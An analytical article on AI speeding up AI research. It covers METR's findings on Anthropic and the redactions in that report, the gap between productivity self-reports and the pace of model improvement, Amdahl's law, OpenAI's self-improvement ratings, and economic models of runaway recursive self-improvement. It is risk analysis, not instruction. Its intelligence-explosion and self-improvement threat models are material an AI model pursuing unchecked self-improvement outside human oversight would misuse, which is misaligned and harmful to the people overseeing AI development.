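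Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from the November report and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether she is right depends partly on what the factor of 2 refers to. METR's doubling is an increase in total progress. METR guesses that AI's share is 80%, which makes AI's own contribution a factor of about 1.7, below 2. But that is relative to 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that earlier help had made research 1.2 times as fast, AI's full effect by October 2026 would be a factor of 2.

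Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its progress was speeding up from month to month. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That is consistent with the later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9, and the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models to the analysis.

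Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded to METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to its scaling policy.

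### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. In return, METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

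McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the arguments on both sides.

His critics are more concerned about who gets to judge those risks. Brinsa argues that delayed disclosure becomes more dangerous as models help build their successors, because the next model may be in use before outsiders have assessed the previous one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. He thinks the United States Congress should demand the full version, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it issue a subpoena. METR did not adopt Anthropic's reasoning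 either. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish's argument is strongest for training methods, which a competitor could copy. It seems weaker for figures such as the growth in staff or in compute for experiments. Those figures would help readers judge AI's share of the acceleration, and a competitor would learn less from them about how to achieve the same speedup. They could still reveal a company's strategy, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was methods and how much was figures. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Protecting trade secrets and avoiding a faster race are both reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

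Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its case is stronger than the one it could publish. The unpublished evidence did persuade people who were initially doubtful, which partly supports his reading. But METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. The unpublished evidence is therefore a reason to be less confident in any estimate of the acceleration, but not to raise the estimate.

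Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate October 2026 agreement that gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. It is unclear whether these terms would have allowed METR to publish the evidence on what drives the acceleration, since some of that evidence may concern model design.

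### Evidence from other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the nearest comparison with OpenAI, an outsider's estimate that AI made research engineering at both companies about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026. The estimate covers only one part of model development, but it gives no reason to think Anthropic was a special case. OpenAI's own figures show its agents completing more research tasks than in March, but agents can become more useful without the company's models improving any faster.

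A similar study of internal scores at OpenAI or Google would help explain the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. If their unreleased models had also begun to improve much faster since late 2025, catching up could not be the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration. If those models had stayed on the old trend, the more likely explanation would be either catching up or something particular to Anthropic's research.

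## Why faster work does not mean equally faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said AI made them 12 times as productive, yet METR judged that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The polls may exaggerate, but both figures could be right if employees do part of their work 12 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before.

Claims about AI's effect on AI research use at least five different quantities, and readers can mistake any of them for the speed of AI progress.

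| Quantity | What it measures | A recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Share of new code that AI wrote | over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Work led by AI | Share of research and development in which AI takes the lead | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Speed on a task | How much faster people finish what they do | 3 times (METR's survey, early 2026) |
| Value of a person's output | How much more useful work a person produces | 1.4 to 2 times (same survey) |
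| Pace of capability | How much faster the models improve | about 2 times at Anthropic, October 2026 |

The last two figures have different baselines, although they look alike. People in METR's survey compared working with AI to working without it, while the baseline for Anthropic's pace is the company's own progress in 2024 and 2025.

### Code written by AI and work led by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but the company couldn't trace, and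 some from other automatic tools, so people wrote less than 20%.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Counting code can also miss useful work, such as fixes that save a lot of time but add almost no code. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days.

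AI can write most of the code without leading most of the research. In May, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code. According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

Neither percentage measures how much faster people work. If people handed 26% of their work entirely to Claude and spent the time they saved on the rest, they would get through the rest about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if they spent much of that time checking Claude's work. It would be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%, which is likely, since researchers there use it mainly as an assistant.

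### How fast people work and how fast they think they work

To know how much time AI saves on a task, you have to know how long the task would have taken without it, and people are bad at guessing this. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with it.

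METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which newer models sped developers up. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, because some developers expected AI to speed up their work and so declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true gain was probably larger than the raw data show.

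Many developers also use several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a task that used to take a developer 60 minutes now takes 90, but she runs three such tasks at once. She now finishes two tasks an hour instead of one.

Self-reports therefore tend to be too high, while a trial like this can now give too low a result. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on such estimates. There is no good way to calculate how much lower, because an error of 40 percentage points with the tools of early 2025 can't simply be subtracted from a fourfold gain with much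 better ones. But the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate what AI adds, because people change what they do when some tasks become quick. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it matters little to her project.

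Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, the same experiments take 20 hours. She can't run more until chips are available, so she spends the other 20 hours on dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. She has done 240 hours' worth of work in 40, so she might report a sixfold gain. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 10 hours of experiments at her old pace, the value of her week has risen by 25%.

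In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic says nobody would have done this work without AI, so the company gained the value of having fewer errors but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026 and published in May. To measure value, it asked workers how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Across three such questions, the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

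These figures are self-reports from an unrepresentative group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

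Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. The estimated multiplier therefore grew by about 54% in the first year but would grow by only 25% in the second. Respondents remembered benefiting from the tools of March 2025, but METR's trial from around that time found that such tools slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, so the respondents' estimates could still be right, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about remembered gains.

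Speed can also understate value. If AI lets a researcher run an important analysis that she couldn't have done without it, there is no unaided time to compare against. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but it is harder for people to judge.

### When only part of the work gets faster

A company's overall speed depends on the work that AI doesn't accelerate as well as the work that it does. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

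overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

- p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up.
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose AI makes 55% of a 40-hour job 12 times as fast. Those 22 hours shrink to 1 hour and 50 minutes, but the other 18 hours stay the same. The job now takes just under 20 hours, so the overall speed has only doubled. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 18 hours, which is 2.2 times as fast as before.

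| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 4 times as fast | If it is 12 times as fast | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 20.0 |

The 12-fold gains that employees reported are therefore compatible with a doubling of the company's pace, if the employees were thinking mainly of the tasks AI helps with. The 55% share was chosen to make the two figures consistent, and nobody has published the real share for Anthropic. A fourfold gain on two-thirds of the work would also double the overall speed.

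The law also shows why using AI for more of the work can matter more than improving its performance on tasks it already does. If AI speeds up 55% of the work, increasing that speedup from 4-fold to 12-fold raises the overall speedup from 1.7-fold to 2.0-fold. Extending the 12-fold speedup to 80% of the work raises the overall speedup to 3.8-fold.

Human code review is now one of the bottlenecks at Anthropic, so the company has Claude review proposed changes too. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, which suggests it could ease the load on human reviewers but not replace them. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

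Safety work can also slow progress, even when other work gets faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI says these and other requirements slow its releases. It has also paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Pausing training delays gains in capability, while delaying a release mainly affects what outsiders can measure.

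Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same and that its parts happen one after another. In real research, people can write code while an experiment runs, or use their extra time to plan better experiments. Economists therefore often prefer equations in which labour can partly substitute for compute. If compute is given a two-thirds weight, which roughly matches OpenAI's spending, a 12-fold gain in each researcher's productivity raises total research effort only about 2.3-fold. This calculation uses different assumptions from Amdahl's law, but it also leaves a large gap between personal productivity and the pace of research.

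Anthropic argues that AI progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could direct much more work. Amdahl's law supports only part of this. If choosing directions took 5% of the original working time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast. Near that limit, better AI assistance would make little further difference. Waiting for large training runs would lower the limit. For the pace to keep rising, AI would have to take over more of the remaining 5% or make each decision about direction more valuable.

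### What OpenAI's milestones mean

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a month after the announcement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successes on tasks of that length needed human intervention. If both figures apply to the same kind of work, agents completed fewer than one in five of these tasks without help. An intern who fails often can still be useful when the failures do little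 harm and are easy to spot, but people have to spend time checking for them.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's figures for the amount of work it gives to agents don't show how many researchers the agents could replace. People decide what needs doing, and several agents then work on separate pieces of it. Handing over more work can speed up a project, but it can also mean that researchers are asking for things they would previously have left undone.

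In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, "High" meant that a model helped about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next threshold, "Critical", required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

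"High" depends on how much help each researcher gets, while "Critical" can depend directly on the pace of progress. A model can reach "High" without doubling the company's pace, because an extra engineer for every researcher would help a lot but wouldn't make experiments finish sooner or provide more chips.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind the rating:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model code and records from failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
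- KernelGen 1P asks it to write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- NanoGPT asks it to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve a trained model at a particular task with limited time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to build a model from competition data, then scores the predictions on examples it hasn't seen.

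Each test has a known answer or a number to improve, and none requires the model to decide which experiment is worth doing. Mowshowitz sees a "huge jump" in the NanoGPT result. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience of using the model internally.

The rating also doesn't show how much researchers use the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default, which did not reach "High". Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra per unit of text and scored less than half a percent lower on one programming benchmark. The two also have similar scores on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, so models with nearly the same general scores can get different ratings.

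### When nobody supplies the score

If models are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do, faster engineering will help less and less as those decisions take up more of the remaining time. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors then graded the agent's work.

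They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

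Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail on two in a row a quarter of the time, and even a success rate of 75% would be hard to rule out statistically. Both papers also came from projects that human researchers had finished, so the test left out projects where people failed too. The graders knew the subject better than anyone, but they already had their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach. Both companies have also released stronger models since July.

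Anthropic reports a very different result from an experiment in which Claude-powered agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

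But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try a great many ideas and always tell whether each one had worked. The method they found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents in the NeurIPS test had no scoring rules and had to judge for themselves what counted as progress. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results, but agents seem to do far better when someone has already defined a numerical score for the research question.

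Anthropic staff tested judgement directly in a smaller study. They found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between Claude's suggestion and what the person had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

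Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could be improved. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one in five human decisions could have been improved and the rest were good, Mythos would have the better idea about 29% of the time. Its suggestions could still help a researcher who knew when to take them, but knowing that also takes judgement.

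### Getting better at what can be scored

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this limit would remain even if AI did all AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks an automated laboratory cut off from the rest of the economy would keep raising its models' test scores without making them much better at most real work.

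Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise. Programming suits them unusually well, because the text of a program is the work itself and a computer can test it. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. An isolated laboratory also couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a more useful model. Even in programming, Reed says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

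A common reply is that future models will need far fewer examples to learn. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Another reply is that AI systems could practise in simulations. But they would need real results to know whether a simulation was accurate, and some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until a product is on the market. Reed also considers models that keep learning after release. He doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell which ways of learning were best without trying them on a wide range of real problems.

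Reed's argument is more convincing about running a company than about AI research. An automated laboratory can run real training experiments to find out whether a new method uses less compute. This could produce the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI companies can also learn what works from how their existing customers use the models. Reed responds that customers would have to share that information, and that collecting it through real use takes time. He admits that he is partly guessing about what data the companies have.

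Anthropic thinks research judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later learn, as they learned to explain jokes. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. This is evidence against a firm barrier between well-specified and vaguer work. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the kind of work can affect the rate in the short term.

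METR limited its estimate of a twofold pace at Anthropic to well-specified tasks. If Reed is right, other abilities could be improving much more slowly than that. If skills carry over easily from work with clear scores, those other abilities should speed up too, perhaps after a delay. METR's few grades for vaguer work have improved, but it's not yet possible to tell from them which is happening.

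## When the feedback would sustain itself

Once AI systems do the research, better software also adds to research effort. This feedback keeps progress accelerating only if the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists test this by replacing the researchers in the research equation with AI systems.

### The loop condition

In that equation, the growth rate of software efficiency A is

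growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here L is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

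Only A changes on the right-hand side, so the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, are above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many would fit into 15 months. With the same β and a λ of 0.35, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. Efficiency still grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

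Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI systems that write research papers. Initially, one system writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. If each later doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of systems.

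This version of the loop adds AI researchers without making them cleverer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

### A burst without a runaway loop

Progress could still jump when AI systems take over research from people, even if r is below 1. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They suggested that full automation might cut the doubling time to roughly a month or two, because many more researchers would be at work.

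The table shows how many months it would take to reach a given number of doublings if the first doubling after automation took one month and the number of chips then stayed fixed.

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.35, β = 0.5) | r = 0.7 (λ = 1, β = 1.43) | Steady six-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 53 | 60 |
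| 20 | 11.2 | 64 | about 1,100 | 120 |

r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how abruptly. With an r of 0.7, the first year would bring about four years' worth of software progress at the old pace if λ is 0.35, or 2.8 years' worth if λ is 1. Eth and Davidson use the slower case, λ = 1, in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Even then, efficiency improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. They compare this to what the best models now gain in a year from better software and more chips combined.

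The burst fades because nothing outside the feedback loop is growing. In the harsher case, the twentieth doubling comes after about 90 years, far later than it would at the old pace, which depends on companies adding people and chips every year. A real company would probably keep buying chips after automating its research, so its progress would not slow this much.

Observers also might not be able to tell until much later whether progress is running away or fading. Five doublings take 4.4 months in the runaway case and 6.2 months in the milder fading case, and nobody can measure software efficiency to within a factor of two.

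### The case for a runaway loop

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI systems could do every task in AI research and development. They expect such systems eventually, but their argument doesn't depend on when they arrive.

They then argue that there would be a huge number of these systems, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run copies. They estimated that this would allow hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model in 2025, and expected many millions within a few years. The main objection, which they also raise, is that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computing needed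 over time, so this limit could delay the burst or make it smaller, but it doesn't directly affect whether r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson base their value of r mainly on the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, whose range extends well below 1. That estimate also measures how much less compute models needed for training, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute models need to run. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models, which would do more research per copy. They consider gains in capability more important than gains in efficiency, and their estimates mostly leave out the gains in capability. If they are right, the true r is higher than 1.4, but no one has measured by how much.

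### Experiments and training time

The last step in the argument is that neither a shortage of compute for experiments nor the time training takes would stop the loop. The compute shortage is the more serious obstacle, because a software-only loop would have no additional chips for experiments.

If labour gets one-third of the weight in research effort and compute gets two-thirds, close to their shares of OpenAI's spending, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/3 − β), and the loop sustains itself only if r is above 3. Few estimates of r for software are that high.

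Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If doubling software efficiency halves the compute that a useful experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, and the condition is again r above 1. This holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of fixed difficulty. If each generation of methods has to be tested on models almost as large as the newest ones, an experiment takes as much of the company's compute as before, and the threshold stays at 3.

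*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines how well labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote that paper, call its findings on this inconclusive. A runaway loop could therefore require an r of 1, an r of 3 or something in between, and better estimates of r alone would not settle which.

Training time also limits the loop by delaying when each new model can start to help. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates the effect of this delay on a self-sustaining loop. If each gain in capability leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect of the first gain can grow at most 1.44-fold a year. Adding chips or staff can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter development cycle can raise it.

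Developers could use more efficient software to shorten training, as Eth and Davidson suggest, but they would give up some capability. After four doublings of efficiency, they could train an equally good model in under six days instead of three months. If they used two of those doublings to improve the model instead, training would take about three weeks. Training time is therefore more likely to slow a runaway loop than to prevent one.

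### The calculation behind "not currently strong enough"

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues start from the same equation but don't assume AI has already automated research. They separate software efficiency from capability, which also depends on training compute. In what they call the core feedback loop, better software raises capability, and more capable models help find better software.

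They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding up the loops' strengths gives the total effect of better software on the discovery of further improvements. Acceleration sustains itself if that total is above 1. For example, suppose 1% better software makes research 0.5% more productive through accumulated knowledge and another 0.6% more productive through more capable AI assistants. The total is 1.1, so growth speeds up.

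Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a much stronger claim.

To apply the condition to current AI, they rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

returns to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity from how scores rise with training compute. The ECI goes up by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points when it doubles. The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, which means that a model one point better on the ECI would have to raise research effort by at least that much. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude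 Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. There was no clear evidence then that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

The 15% threshold holds up fairly well if the inputs change. It equals the yearly growth in research effort (a tripling, or 1.1 in natural logarithms) divided by the number of ECI points that software adds each year. The inputs behind the 15% figure imply that software adds about 7 points a year, half of the ECI's recent yearly rise of 14. For 9% to be enough, software would have to add about 12 of the 14 points, a larger share than even the high estimates of software progress imply.

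The 9% is much less certain. It may be far too high, because it relies on self-reports and treats a gain in personal productivity as an equal gain in research effort. If labour has a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort only 1.6-fold, which is about 3% per ECI point rather than 9%.

But an average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain, or about 6% after adjusting for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising, citing OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

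Two of the contributors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself, it could weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary growth spurts are very likely, because AI may help most with steps whose results are quick to check. If two steps each used half of the training compute and AI could improve only one of them, even reducing that step's compute to zero would only double efficiency.

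Better models earn AI companies more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the models further. This already happens, and it could let progress sustain its own acceleration even if software improvements alone were too weak to do so. This feedback loop would be slower than a software-only one because data centres take years to build. At present, most of the companies' spending is funded by investors, whose willingness to invest depends on expectations as well as on what the models can do.

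### How much stronger the loop would have to be

In a September 2026 essay, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while comparing the 9% with the 15% threshold suggests a factor of only 1.7. The same formula can give a gap as large as Naam's if labour has a one-third weight. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger if AI makes researchers four times as productive, and about 11 times stronger if it makes them twice as productive. Kwa considers twofold a minimum for Anthropic, but it is the top of the range in METR's survey. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on how much of a researcher's personal productivity gain turns into faster research.

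To support his view, Naam cites OpenAI's records of real research tasks, in which its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also notes that Anthropic's index of AI's role in its research recorded no work that AI had completed fully autonomously. These are good reasons to doubt that a laboratory could soon run without people. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because an assistant that needs constant supervision can still make its supervisor much faster.

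The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their argument that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. That shows β is positive, which Eth and Davidson also assume, but a runaway loop is still possible as long as λ is larger than β.

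METR's November findings on Anthropic came after both Naam's estimate and the 9% calculation. They would mainly change the figure for how much AI adds to research effort, because they are based on the company's results rather than on how productive employees feel. METR judged that progress had doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the increase and no contribution from faster growth in training compute.

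Suppose software and compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress. For total progress to double, software's contribution must then have tripled. Without AI's additional help, it would have been 1.4 times as large as before, so AI made software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If λ is 0.75, that speedup takes about 2.8 times as much research effort. That is an average increase of less than 7% per point over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The models Anthropic had by October were better than Opus 4.8, so the true average is lower.

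By this rough estimate, the loop at Anthropic is stronger than the 3% that self-reports imply after adjusting for labour's share, but less than half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. The estimate depends on METR's judgement and is at least as uncertain. Like the 9%, it is also an average, so it could hide a recent rise.

METR's findings also affect estimates of the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated these returns by dividing one growth rate by the other, but that shortcut no longer works at Anthropic if its software progress has tripled. METR found that returns were not strongly diminishing and that a shortage of experiment compute was unlikely to stop progress within a year. Both findings weaken the case that the feedback would fade quickly, although neither gives a value for r.

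METR's report seems to weaken Naam's argument that there was no sign of faster progress, at least for Anthropic. But Anthropic kept adding staff and chips throughout the period, so its record doesn't show whether the loop alone could sustain the acceleration.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors but expects losses at each step to reduce the gains. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop requires models that keep improving themselves, gains that grow from one generation to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions.

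One source of friction is that AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. A second source is that adding agents helps less and less. Many researchers can find useful work for three or four agents a day and some for 30 or 40, but very few could for 300 or 400. The agents also tend to propose similar solutions because they are copies of similar models. Finally, people will still argue over and decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

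The declining value of extra agents means a low λ in the research equation. If λ is 0.35, doubling the number of agents produces only 27% more research. A low λ also lowers r, so it could stop a runaway loop even if ideas got harder to find quite slowly. With β at 0.5, the loop can't sustain itself if λ is below 0.5. But Lambert's examples mostly concern how many agents a person can direct. If AI systems learned to divide up work and choose directions themselves, λ might be higher than for a team that relies on human supervisors.

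The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, makes the opposing case. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields computers can check results and models can practise thousands of times. In mathematics, models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much work a week. But with a one-third weight for labour, that gain in labour would raise research effort only about 3.7-fold unless experiments also became cheaper or faster.

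A reader of Lambert's article objected that new models will overcome the growing complexity by writing much better training data for their successors, especially in mathematics and programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works well in those subjects because a model can write many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. The objection is weaker for Lambert's main example, because there is not yet an automatic check for whether a model has become more useful overall.

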